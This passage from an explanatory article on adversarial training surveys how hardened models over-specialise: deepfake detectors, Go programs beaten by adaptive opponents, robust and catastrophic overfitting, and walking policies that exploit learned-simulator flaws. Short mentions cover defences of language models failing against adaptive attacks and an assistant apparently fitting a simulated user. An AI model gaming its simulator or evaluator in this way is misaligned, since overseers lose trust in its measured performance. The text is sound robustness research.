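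Whether this counts as over-specialisation depends on the comparison. The classifier trained with a limit of 32 still scored more than twice as high on unforeseen attacks as the one trained on no attacks. Researchers can tell that the strongest training went too far only by comparing it with milder training, which is a good reason to train and test at several strengths.

Limiting the total size of the change across the image, instead of the change to each colour value, also raised the best average score on unforeseen attacks, to 50.7. The classifier with that score recognised 76.8% of ordinary photographs. Some training challenges therefore prepare a model for a wider range of difficulties than others, but this classifier still lacked about half of the achievable resistance.

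### When the data change as well

A held-out test usually changes the difficulty but keeps the same sort of photographs, while in use both may change. Serrano and colleagues trained all their detectors on FaceForensics++, which contains forgeries made with four methods, and also tested them on Celeb-DF-V2, a collection of pictures made with a fifth. As before, the figures are the percentage of attacked images that the detectors misjudged, now averaged over all three attacks. The attacker developed each attack on a detector with either the same design as the target or a different one.

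| Attacks used in training | FaceForensics++, same design | FaceForensics++, different design | Celeb-DF-V2, same design | Celeb-DF-V2, different design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| FGSM | 31.5 | 37.1 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| PGD | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| FPBA | 28.6 | 44.3 | 47.5 | 51.7 |
| All three | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| All three, made with all five designs | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

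Every kind of training reduced errors on the familiar collection, and training on all three attacks nearly eliminated them, but most kinds increased errors on the other collection. There, detectors trained on FGSM misjudged 66.1% of attacked images, compared with 53.0% for detectors trained on no attacks. Among the strategies in the table, only FPBA training reduced errors on that collection, and only by 4 to 6 percentage points.

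This problem did not show up in the ordinary test. On unattacked pictures from Celeb-DF-V2, the detectors scored 79.8 before the extra training and between 81.7 and 82.9 after it, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. They had become slightly better at recognising unfamiliar forgeries, even though in most cases they had also become easier to fool with attacked ones.

In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) had earlier looked for the same problem on a much larger scale. Their three simple tasks were telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. They trained 240 models that differed in design, source of photographs (Bing or Google), balance between the two classes and type of training, then ran about 130,000 tests with 13 attacks. Seven used a model to calculate the most damaging change, and the rest were simple edits such as blurring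 or blacking out part of the picture.

The *mitigation rate* measures the benefit of training as the fall in an attack's success rate divided by the original success rate. If training reduces the success rate from 80% to 20%, the mitigation rate is 75%. If the success rate rises from 2% to 3%, the mitigation rate is −50%, even though the attack succeeds on only one more image in a hundred.

Adversarial training made the model easier to fool in 20.53% of the tests, as shown by a negative mitigation rate. The average loss in those cases was 35.89%. But 72.53% of them involved attacks that had succeeded less than a fifth of the time before the training, and when the training made the model more vulnerable to the strongest attacks, the average loss was under 3%. Most of the failures therefore had little practical effect, even though the relative losses were large.

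Failures were more common when the attacker's model and the target had different designs. These pairings made up two-thirds of the total but produced 81% of the failures, so training was about 2.2 times as likely to backfire against an attack prepared on a different design. Pairs whose photographs came from different sources made up half of the total and produced 48% of the failures, so the source made no such difference. Bing and Google pictures of cats are presumably much more alike than two collections of forged faces, which may be why Serrano and colleagues found a larger effect.

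The training method that worked best against strong attacks generated new attacks throughout training and gradually made them stronger. It reduced the success of some attacks on the bicycle task by up to 97%. When it backfired, it also had the largest average loss of any method, at 52.56%. Training on noise and other simple edits gave smaller gains and losses.

Adversarial training can also help with changes that nobody simulated. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bioacoustics*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained models to identify birds from their calls. The test recordings differed from the training data in environment and recording method. With no attack applied, adversarial training improved performance on these recordings by an average of 10.5% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 40 to about 44.

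The bird study's result is mostly consistent with the deepfake results, despite the apparent contradiction. Its gain was on unattacked recordings, and the deepfake detectors also improved a little on unattacked pictures from the unfamiliar collection, but their resistance to attacks didn't carry over. A company worried about different microphones and one worried about hostile users could therefore run the same training and correctly reach opposite conclusions.

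### Losses in ordinary performance

This kind of training often leaves ordinary performance almost unchanged. In eight of the nine types of training that Marchiori and colleagues tried, the average score on unattacked pictures stayed within 0.2% of the original. The exception, which combined FGSM and PGD, lost 4.26%. However, the tasks were easy, with two possible answers, and four-fifths of the training pictures were unattacked.

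Adversarial training has worked less well for robots. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) studied whether newer methods had made it worthwhile for real robots, looking at driving, indoor navigation and gesture recognition. The newer methods improved the tradeoff slightly, but the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by about a factor of ten. A robot spends nearly all its time on inputs that nobody has attacked, so even a small loss of accuracy on those can outweigh a large gain on attacked inputs.

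On CIFAR-10, the 2017 method of adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.64 percentage points and raised it on attacked ones by 44.04. If all errors are equally harmful, the training reduces total harm only when attackers have altered more than about 15% of the photographs. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, that threshold falls to about 0.2%. Developers therefore need to estimate how common and how harmful attacks are before they can say whether a result is good.

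### Gains that come from a weak test

A model can also appear to resist an attack because the attack itself isn't working properly. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes one way this happens with models that classify text. Many attacks make a small edit to the text, check whether the model has become less confident, and keep the edit if it has, so they work only if the confidence figure changes.

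Suppose a model scores two labels and picks the higher, and the correct label leads by 40. The usual formula turns this lead into a probability so close to 1 that a computer working at ordinary precision stores it as exactly 1. If the attacker replaces a word and the lead falls to 30, the stored probability is still 1. The edit seems to have had no effect, so the attacker abandons an approach that might have worked after a few more word changes.

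Dividing every score by the same number before calculating the probabilities solves the problem. With a divisor of 20, the leads become 2 and 1.5, and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.82, so the attacker can now tell that the edit helped. The model's answers stay the same because the division doesn't change which label has the higher score.

Raina and colleagues found that training can accidentally make a model overconfident in this way, and that the apparent gain in robustness disappears once the attacker rescales the scores. They recommend including the rescaling in every such test. More generally, if an attack suddenly stops working after training, developers should check that it still has a signal to guide its search before concluding that the model has become more robust.

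### Fresh opponents for a defended Go program

Testing against adaptive opponents is the hardest of the five tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most of the language-model defences they examined, including some trained on fixed collections of attacks, failed against opponents that adapted to them. The board game Go allows more precise study because its rules define what an attacker may do and every game has a clear result.

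In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of the research, learns by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores what could follow. Each step of the search is a *visit*, and with more visits per move, the program looks further into a position before playing. According to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), about 64 visits per move are enough for KataGo to play better than any human in ordinary games.

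In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move and 72% when KataGo used ten million, although it loses to amateurs. It let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, then surrounded the ring and captured it. Amateurs can easily prevent this by capturing the group inside the ring first, but KataGo usually failed to do so.

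#### Training on known losing positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. This defence cut the win rate of the opponent that had inspired it to 0%.

Tseng and colleagues then retrained that opponent against the defended program. They could submit any position to KataGo's network and see its output, but they couldn't inspect its internal numbers. The retrained opponent won 92% of games using a slightly different ring, and its training took 8% as much computing as the defended program's. The table gives more detailed results for several versions. Opponents always used 600 visits per move. The computing figures compare an opponent's total training, including training inherited from earlier opponents, with that of the program it attacked.

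| Program under attack | Opponent | Opponent's computing | Visits by the program | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
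| After nine rounds of defence | Ninth-round opponent | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ninth-round opponent | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | New opponent | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defence | New opponent | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |

The "gift" attack, which used no ring, led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier board positions then prevented it from capturing a stone in return. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and the retrained ring attack to the practice games. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% and the ring attack's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues retrained an older opponent against the May version, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The retraining took the equivalent of 293 days on a single graphics processor, compared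 with about 41,500 for training KataGo.

So KataGo twice passed a test against a known attack and then failed against a new one. A developer who had tested only with the old opponents would have seen their win rates fall to 3% and 0% and concluded that the problem was solved.

#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Next, the researchers trained their own defended version, starting from the 2022 network. In each round, they trained the program against the latest opponent until its results stopped improving, then retrained the opponent against the improved program. The program played 18% of its training games against the opponent and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

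In each defence, the program soon won more than 95% of games against the opponent it was training with, using 256 visits. All nine defences together took 282 processor-days, while training the nine opponents took 5,114. Defending against a known attack therefore takes far less computation than finding the next one.

As the earlier procedure recommends, Tseng and colleagues then trained new opponents that had played no part in the nine rounds. At 512 visits, the first won 81% of its games against the defended program, after training with less than 5% of the computing used to train the program. The second won 91% after training with 9%. At 256 visits, the first new opponent learned to beat the defended program sooner than the original opponent had learned to beat the undefended one.

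All these opponents still relied on rings, but varied the ring's size, its position and the shape of the group inside it. People hardly notice such differences when defending, and someone who knows how to beat one version can beat them all, but the program apparently had to learn each variation separately. An expert human player reproduced several of the attacks by hand.

The nine rounds also made the network weaker at ordinary play. The final version lost 66% of its games against the 2022 network it had started from, with 4,096 visits each.

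The researchers had tested every opponent against every version of the program, which gave them a matrix of the kind described above. The ninth-round opponent beat every version, even at high visit counts. Three of the eight earlier opponents, from rounds five, six and eight, had each done badly against the version they were trained to beat once it used 16 or more visits, probably because they got stuck during training. Those three results alone would have made the versions look robust. One failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works, since the attacker may have been unlucky or stopped too soon.

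#### A different kind of network

KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. One theory was that such a network relies on local clues to evaluate whether a group is safe, and so makes errors on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that the program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

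Without retraining, the original opponent beat the transformer program in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. A retrained opponent won 78% at 65,536 visits, which shows that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. The retrained opponent had used more than four times as much computing as the transformer program, so the result doesn't show that the new design took little computing to attack.

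Mixing the two designs may help somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) alternates convolutional and transformer layers and reports a large drop in the original opponent's success rate, which had averaged 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe the mixed network as more robust but still vulnerable.

By August 2026, KataGo had its own transformer-based network. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, says in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the network gives significantly stronger analysis and misreads complicated fights less often. These are gains in ordinary performance, and the earlier experiment gives no reason to assume they extend to opponents trained specifically to beat the network.

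#### What protection remained

The defences did make attacks harder, especially when the program searched more. Against the December 2023 version, the retrained ring attack's win rate fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. The two new opponents that had done well against the nine-round version at 512 visits won only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096. When the undefended program searched more, the original opponent lost much less of its advantage.

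Extra search slows every move, and it gave only incomplete protection. The ninth-round opponent had trained against no more than 512 visits and still won 42% of games at 65,536. The two weaker opponents may not have reached their limit. Their progress had levelled off when the researchers stopped, but the original opponent had also made little progress for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts.

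## Finding out why a model has over-specialised

The company in the road-sign example knows that fog training lowered its model's accuracy in rain by 8 points, but not why. It needs to find the cause before it can choose a remedy. More photographs will help if the model had too few to learn from, but not if the program that adds the fog always adds it the same way.

Research suggests four main causes of over-specialisation, and several can affect one model at once. The training may have made the model rely on different features, given it too few examples, taught it patterns specific to the program that generates the challenges, or taught it a separate response to each variant.

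### A shift to different features

Training on a challenge teaches the model to rely more on features that still work under the challenge and less on others, even if the others were more accurate on ordinary inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a small mathematical example. The version below uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

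Each input has a label, +1 or −1, one strong feature and 10,000 weak features. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.02 in the label's direction, and has the right sign only 50.8% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features cancels most of the noise, because the average has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its mean is two standard deviations from zero, so it has the right sign 97.7% of the time.

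An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.04 can move the average's expected value from 0.02 to −0.02, and the average is then right only 2.3% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.04 can't change its sign.

| What the model relies on | No attack | Under attack | Strong feature right only 60% of the time, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
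| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 60% |

Adversarial training makes the model rely more on the strong feature, which lowers ordinary accuracy by 2.7 points and raises accuracy under attack by more than 92 points. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a standard linear classifier behaves this way when the weak features are at least twice as strong as they are here.

The last column extends the published example with a change after training that the attacker never simulated, which leaves the strong feature right only 60% of the time. The hardened model's accuracy drops with it, while the ordinary model's stays at 97.7%. The hardened model has over-specialised even though its training had ample data and a perfect search for attacks. In practice, ordinary training would use both kinds of feature. The best combination is right 99.2% of the time on ordinary inputs, 9.8% under attack and 95.7% after the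 strong feature becomes unreliable, so the contrast with the hardened model remains.

No model can avoid the trade-off in this example. An attacked input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so a model that gets one right gets the other wrong. The first kind makes up 95% of attacked inputs, and the second makes up 5% of ordinary ones. For each point of ordinary accuracy that a model gains on the second kind, it therefore loses 19 points of accuracy under attack. A model that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs can be right on at most 19% of attacked ones.

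#### Evidence from photographs

In photographs, the background can be the feature that later becomes unreliable. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) tested 20 adversarially trained networks on pictures of objects pasted onto backgrounds from either the same class or random classes. A model that uses the background as a clue does worse with the random ones. One adversarially trained network lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds changed from same-class to random, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary network of the same design.

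Moayeri and colleagues explain this by the limit on how much the attacker can change the image. An attacker can concentrate the whole change on the object if the model looks only there, but has to spread it more thinly if the model also uses the background. This reasoning applies when the limit is on the total size of the change. When the limit is on each colour value, the attacker can alter the background without changing the object any less, so the model usually gains nothing by relying on the background. The results broadly fit this explanation, as the background mattered more than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten networks trained with a limit on the total, and for five of the ten trained with a limit on each value.

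Kang and colleagues found that limiting the total gave the best average resistance to attacks left out of training. The same choice also increased reliance on backgrounds more often.

A meaningless clue can even improve a model's score on a test of how well it resists attacks. Moayeri and colleagues tinted most pictures from five CIFAR-10 classes slightly red and most from the other five slightly green. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better the networks resisted attacks, as long as the test pictures were tinted the same way.

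Training on perturbed data doesn't always shift a model towards misleading features. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) identifies conditions in which it reduces reliance on them. When the change to each value was limited, this happened if the misleading feature matched the label often but not almost always. It also happened with a nearly perfect match if the genuine feature was easy to learn. The experiments used artificial data, so it isn't clear how often real photographs meet these conditions.

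Fog and contrast changes are a more direct example of harm. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), adversarial training made networks more resistant to noise and many kinds of blur, but it reduced their accuracy in simulated fog and lowered it from 85.66% to 55.29% on pictures with the most severe contrast change. The proposed explanation is that noise mostly alters fine detail, while fog and contrast changes mostly alter the broad pattern of light and dark. Adversarial training had made the networks less sensitive to changes in fine detail but more sensitive to changes in the broad pattern, so training for one kind of challenge can conflict with training for another.

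#### How to check for it

To check for a shift in features, developers change one feature at a time and compare the hardened model with the control. The road-sign company could paste the same signs onto different roadsides, remove their colour or break up their outlines. If broken outlines lower the fog-trained model's score by 20 points and the control's by 5, the fog training has made the model more dependent on outlines, which streaks of rain could also break up.

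The company should compare what share of its accuracy each model loses, because a hardened model often starts from a lower score. Moayeri and colleagues made this comparison using ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed at odd angles and in unusual places. Hardened networks lost a larger share of their accuracy on ObjectNet than ordinary networks did. Both kinds lost about the same share on pictures with added noise or blur, which leave the link between object and background intact.

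### Too few examples

A set of photographs large enough for ordinary training may be too small for adversarial training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports robust overfitting, in which accuracy on new attacked photographs peaked during adversarial training and then fell, while the loss on the attacked training photographs kept improving. In ordinary training, continuing for longer rarely does much harm.

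| Photographs and limit on each colour value | Best accuracy under attack during training | Accuracy under attack at the end |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), limit of 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, limit of 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, limit of 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, limit of 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The peak on CIFAR-10 came shortly after the training program first reduced the size of its adjustments to the weights. Reducing them more gradually made the curve smoother, but the model still overfitted and the peak was lower.

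*Early stopping* recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training photographs, tested the network on attacked versions of them during training, and kept the version of the network that did best. In a run with a smaller network, that version classified 53.1% of attacked test photographs correctly. The best version from the whole run, which they could identify only by looking at the test results, scored 53.3%.

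Stopping training at the right time also accounted for much of the apparent progress since 2017. When Rice and colleagues stopped Mądry and colleagues' method at its best point, it scored 57.7% on the test originally used for TRADES. The published TRADES score was 56.6%, which also came from an early version of the network. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its accuracy under attack fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

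One plausible explanation is that a large network can memorise the right answer for every permitted version of each training photograph, as adversarial training requires, without learning a rule that works on new photographs. Results with extra data support this. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier, the severe overfitting disappeared, although accuracy varied a lot from one pass through the data to the next. With early stopping as well, accuracy under attack reached 59.8%. None of the other remedies they tried, including blanking out patches of the pictures and blending pairs of them, clearly improved on early stopping alone.

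A shortage of data may not be the whole explanation. Larger networks reached higher peak accuracy but still got worse afterwards, and Rice and colleagues say that existing theory doesn't fully explain why.

To detect robust overfitting, developers attack both the training photographs and a held-out set at regular intervals and plot the model's accuracy on each. They have to generate new attacks against the current model each time. If accuracy keeps rising on the training photographs but falls on the held-out ones, training has gone on too long for the amount of data.

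#### When training on the challenge makes the same challenge harder

With very little data, adversarial training can produce a worse model than ordinary training from the start, even on the challenge used in training. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) proved this for a linear classifier and attacks that reduce the information about the right answer. Its examples of such attacks include blurring or darkening a picture of a bird and covering part of an object.

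In one proof, each input has one meaningful feature and many features of pure noise, and there are fewer training examples than noise features. Suppose the meaningful feature is +6 for one class and −6 for the other. With so few examples, a classifier could separate the two classes in the training data using the noise alone. Ordinary training finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, and it gives the meaningful feature a lot of weight because the classes are 12 apart on it.

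Now suppose an attacker can move the meaningful feature by 4.5 towards the boundary. The attacked training examples have values of +1.5 and −1.5, which are 3 apart, while their noise is unchanged. The classifier therefore gives that feature a quarter of its former weight relative to the noise. With 1,000 features and 50 training examples, the formula gives an error rate under this attack of about 2% after ordinary training and about 30% after adversarial training. The theorem also shows that the error rate rises steadily with the strength of the attack used in training.

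Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in neural networks trained to tell water birds from land birds. They added motion blur to each bird, then pasted it onto a background. With 20 training pictures, training on blurred birds gave more errors on blurred birds than ordinary training did, but with 50 it gave fewer. Early stopping didn't remove the problem. With the small training sets, the networks trained on blurred birds changed their answers slightly less often when a bird was blurred, but they made many more mistakes on unblurred birds.

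This result doesn't apply to every small dataset. Adversarial training helped even with few pictures when the attack was a limited change to all the pixels. Tsipras and colleagues found that it could also improve ordinary accuracy when data were scarce, especially on handwritten digits. Fog is probably more like the blurred birds, because it hides part of the sign.

Developers can check whether a shortage of data is to blame by repeating the training with increasing amounts, such as 500, 1,000 and 2,000 photographs, and training a control at each size. If the hardened model starts behind the control but then overtakes it, the main problem was a shortage of data. If it stays behind however much data they add, the cause is probably something else, such as a shift in features.

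### Whether the loss of ordinary accuracy is inevitable

In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the hardened model loses ordinary accuracy however much data it has. If the loss instead comes from having too few examples, more data should remove it. A company might accept the first kind of loss because it is unavoidable, but would want to correct the second.

The trade-off in the example holds because nothing in the input is both highly accurate and hard to alter. This may not be true of photographs. People recognise most attacked photographs without difficulty, which suggests that the photographs do contain such information. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models sometimes beat people on standard tests, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore, and that training which removes those features would still reduce accuracy.

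Later findings suggest that much of the loss may come from the data. Clarysse and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that training on attacked examples can raise the ordinary error rate when examples are scarce, even if a perfect classifier exists. They also cite two experimental studies, from 2021 and 2022, that suggest low-quality data is the main cause of the trade-off for small changes to pixels. Bartoldson and colleagues' model fits this explanation. It was trained on far more data than the 2017 method used, and it scored only about a point below an ordinary network on unattacked photographs.

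*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that the conflict arises because developers measure accuracy under one fixed set of conditions. A model can score well there by using shortcuts, so a method that discourages shortcuts lowers the score. The paper proposes relying on features that determine the answer, such as the symbol on a road sign, because these stay reliable when conditions change. Identifying those features first can be difficult. In the extended example above, the weak features remain reliable and the strong one doesn't, but nothing in the original training data would have revealed this. To find out, the developers would need data from several environments or some knowledge of how the features arise.

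The evidence suggests that more or cleaner data can reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy, but we don't yet know whether some loss is unavoidable on real photographs. A company should therefore try this before it accepts a loss.

### Habits of the challenge generator

Challenges generated by a program, whether an attack algorithm or a simulator, have regularities that real challenges lack. A model can do well in training by learning those regularities.

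#### Single-step attacks

The clearest case is *catastrophic overfitting*, a sudden collapse that can occur when training uses a fast, single-step attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) studied it in *Fast is better than free*, using CIFAR-10 images in which each colour value could change by at most 8. They trained networks with several versions of the attack and tested them with PGD, which takes many small steps.

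| Attack used in training | Ordinary photographs | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the original photograph | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with early stopping | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8 from a random starting point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10 from a random starting point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16 from a random starting point | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Suppose a colour value in the original photograph is 120. A single step of 8 changes it to 112 or 128, or occasionally leaves it at 120, but never produces a value in between, such as 124. A step of 16 from a random starting point always ends at 112 or 128. Smaller steps from a random start produce values in between, and the networks trained on those resisted PGD.

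Wong and colleagues infer that the collapsed networks had become resistant only at the few values the attack produced. When they ran PGD against a collapsed network, the damaging changes it found tended to lie between the original value and the limit, whereas those it found against a network that hadn't collapsed tended to lie near the limit.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes another part of the mechanism. The attack uses the gradient to choose a direction, and training can alter the network until the gradient no longer points towards a damaging change. The attack then fails even though damaging changes still exist. The two accounts are compatible, but *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) says existing methods still don't adequately explain the collapse.

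Testing on new photographs doesn't reveal this problem if the test uses the same attack as training. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which the collapse came around the 13th pass through the data. Accuracy under a ten-step attack suddenly fell, while accuracy under the single-step attack used in training jumped on both the training photographs and new ones. The network had overfitted to the attack, whereas in robust overfitting a network overfits to the training photographs.

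Developers can check for over-specialisation by testing the model with a different, stronger generator. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step attack on one small batch of training photographs after each pass, and stopped training when accuracy dropped sharply. This takes little computation and, as the table shows, it preserved resistance in a network that would otherwise have had none.

#### Flaws in a simulator

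In reinforcement learning, a policy can earn a high reward by reaching situations that the simulator gets wrong. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) documents a case involving ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The researchers rebuilt several simulators and trained walking policies inside them. Each simulator was a neural network trained on recordings to predict how the robot would move next.

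The rebuilt simulators predicted held-out recordings accurately, but the policies trained in them failed outside them. In the simulators that used a single network, the robot fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes. With the same policies, it fell in all 80 episodes when physics, not the network, determined its movements.

None of the 10,000 rows of training data recorded a fall, so the simulators had no examples of what leads to one. Even when the researchers gave them the true sequence of events, they predicted a fall in the next 0.2 seconds in only 0% to 12% of the cases where one occurred. The policies' simulated states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the original developers' policy. Training therefore barely penalised a policy for walking unstably. The researchers reached this explanation by examining the failed policies. Training a simulator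 on recordings that include falls would be a stronger test of it.

A simulator built from equations can have the same weakness. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a robotic fish, suggests that a policy will exploit anything its simulator can't penalise, such as commands for rapid movements that the motor can't reproduce. The researchers restricted their policy to a few properties of the swimming motion to keep it where the simulator was reasonably accurate. They say their experiments don't prove the general claim, because they never ran an unrestricted policy on the fish.

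Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the underlying problem "simulation optimisation bias". They estimate it during training to decide when to stop. A simpler check is to run the policy in a second simulator that was built differently and is unlikely to have all the same flaws. Developers can also measure how far the policy has moved from the data behind the simulator, and replay known accidents to see whether the simulator predicts them. Testing the simulator on recordings of normal operation isn't enough, as the walking robot shows.

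A language model that plays a user is also a simulator. Suh and colleagues' writing assistant improved with its simulated user but not with real people, so it may have learned what that simulated user responds to.

### Separate responses to known variants

A model may learn each training variant as a separate case without learning what the variants have in common. A person who has learned to read signs through a dirty windscreen can usually read one wherever the dirt is. A model might instead learn one response to dirt on the left and another to dirt on the right, and then fail when the dirt is in the middle.

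Several results fit this explanation. The defended Go program lost to new versions of the ring attack that a person would defend against in the same way as the old ones, and Geirhos and colleagues' network performed well on one kind of noise but not on another that looks much the same to people. Less direct evidence comes from Wong and colleagues' collapsed networks, which seemed to resist changes only at the values used in training.

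These results only partly support the explanation, because they show how the models behaved but not what they had learned internally. A network could have learned a general concept of a surrounded group of stones and still compute it incorrectly for large rings. Each failure could also have another cause. The two kinds of noise may have led the network to rely on different features, and the single-step attack had a pattern that the networks could learn.

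Other results count against a strict version of the explanation, in which every response is completely separate. Serrano and colleagues' deepfake detectors gained some resistance to attacks they hadn't trained on. Cobbe and colleagues' game-playing agents did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones once they had trained on enough of them. Models may therefore learn separate responses only until they have seen enough variants, in which case the question is how many the task requires.

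Developers can look for over-specialisation by changing a familiar challenge in small steps. The road-sign company could train on fog of three densities and test at 20, including some between those three. High accuracy at the training densities with dips in between would suggest that the model has learned a separate response to each. If accuracy instead declined smoothly as the fog thickened, that would suggest the model has learned something more general, though imperfectly.

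Another test is to keep one variant out of training and gradually increase the number of other variants the model trains on. If the score on the missing variant rises, the model is learning something the variants share. If it stays flat while the scores on the trained variants rise, adding more variants of the same kind is unlikely to help. Language models can also fail on new variants by reverting to behaviour from their original training, and this test can't distinguish that from learning a separate response to each variant.

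### Matching symptoms to causes

The checks on a single attacked batch and on held-out photographs take little time, so developers can run them during training. The other checks require new test material or another training run. Each symptom in the table suggests where to look first but doesn't prove the cause, and a model with several problems may show several symptoms.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
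|---|---|---|
| The model does well on the trained challenge but worse than the control when the background, contrast or another property changes | A shift to different features | Change one feature at a time and compare the share of accuracy each model loses |
| Accuracy under attack rises on training examples and falls on new ones | Too few examples for the length of training | Attack both sets afresh at regular intervals and plot the results |
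| The model is worse than the control even on the challenge it trained on | Too few examples of a challenge that hides the subject | Repeat the training and the control with increasing amounts of data |
| The model resists the training attack on new examples but fails against a stronger attack | Habits of the attack algorithm | Run a multi-step attack on a small batch after each pass through the data |
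| A policy or assistant scores very well in its simulator and poorly elsewhere | Flaws or habits of the simulator | Test in a second simulator, measure the distance from the recorded data and replay known failures |
| The model handles every known variant but fails on similar new ones | Separate responses to known variants | Vary the challenge in small steps, and test on a missing variant while adding others to training |

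## Widening the training and stopping it in time

If the checks show that the road-sign model relies too heavily on whatever stays visible in simulated fog, the company's easiest correction is to add other difficulties it can already simulate, such as rain and glare. Training against several opponents takes more setup, and collecting real examples takes staff time. Whatever it adds, the company also has to decide when to stop training.

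### More kinds of challenge

A developer with several kinds of challenge can train on their average or on the worst of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, defined both for attacks on images. For each photograph, a separate search finds the most damaging change of each kind. *Average training* lowers the mean loss over all the resulting versions. *Worst-of-several training* uses only the version with the highest loss. If S₁ to Sₙ are the challenge sets and the other symbols are those of the min-max objective, the two aims are

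average: min over θ of E [ (1/n) × sum over i of ( max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ) ]

worst of several: min over θ of E [ max over i of ( max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ) ].

Test results can differ in the same way. Suppose a model misclassifies three photographs out of ten when noise is added, and three others when they are rotated. Its average accuracy is 70%, but an attacker who picks the more effective change for each photograph can fool it on six, which lowers its accuracy to 40%. Average accuracy is a suitable measure for weather, which isn't chosen to make the model fail, while worst-case accuracy is more suitable when someone is attacking it.

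Each added kind of attack increases the computation that training needs. In one of Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, the search took 10 steps for one kind of attack and 20 for the other, so training on both took 30 steps per photograph. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) describes a way to approximate the average with less computation, by picking one kind at random each time.

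#### Why two kinds can conflict

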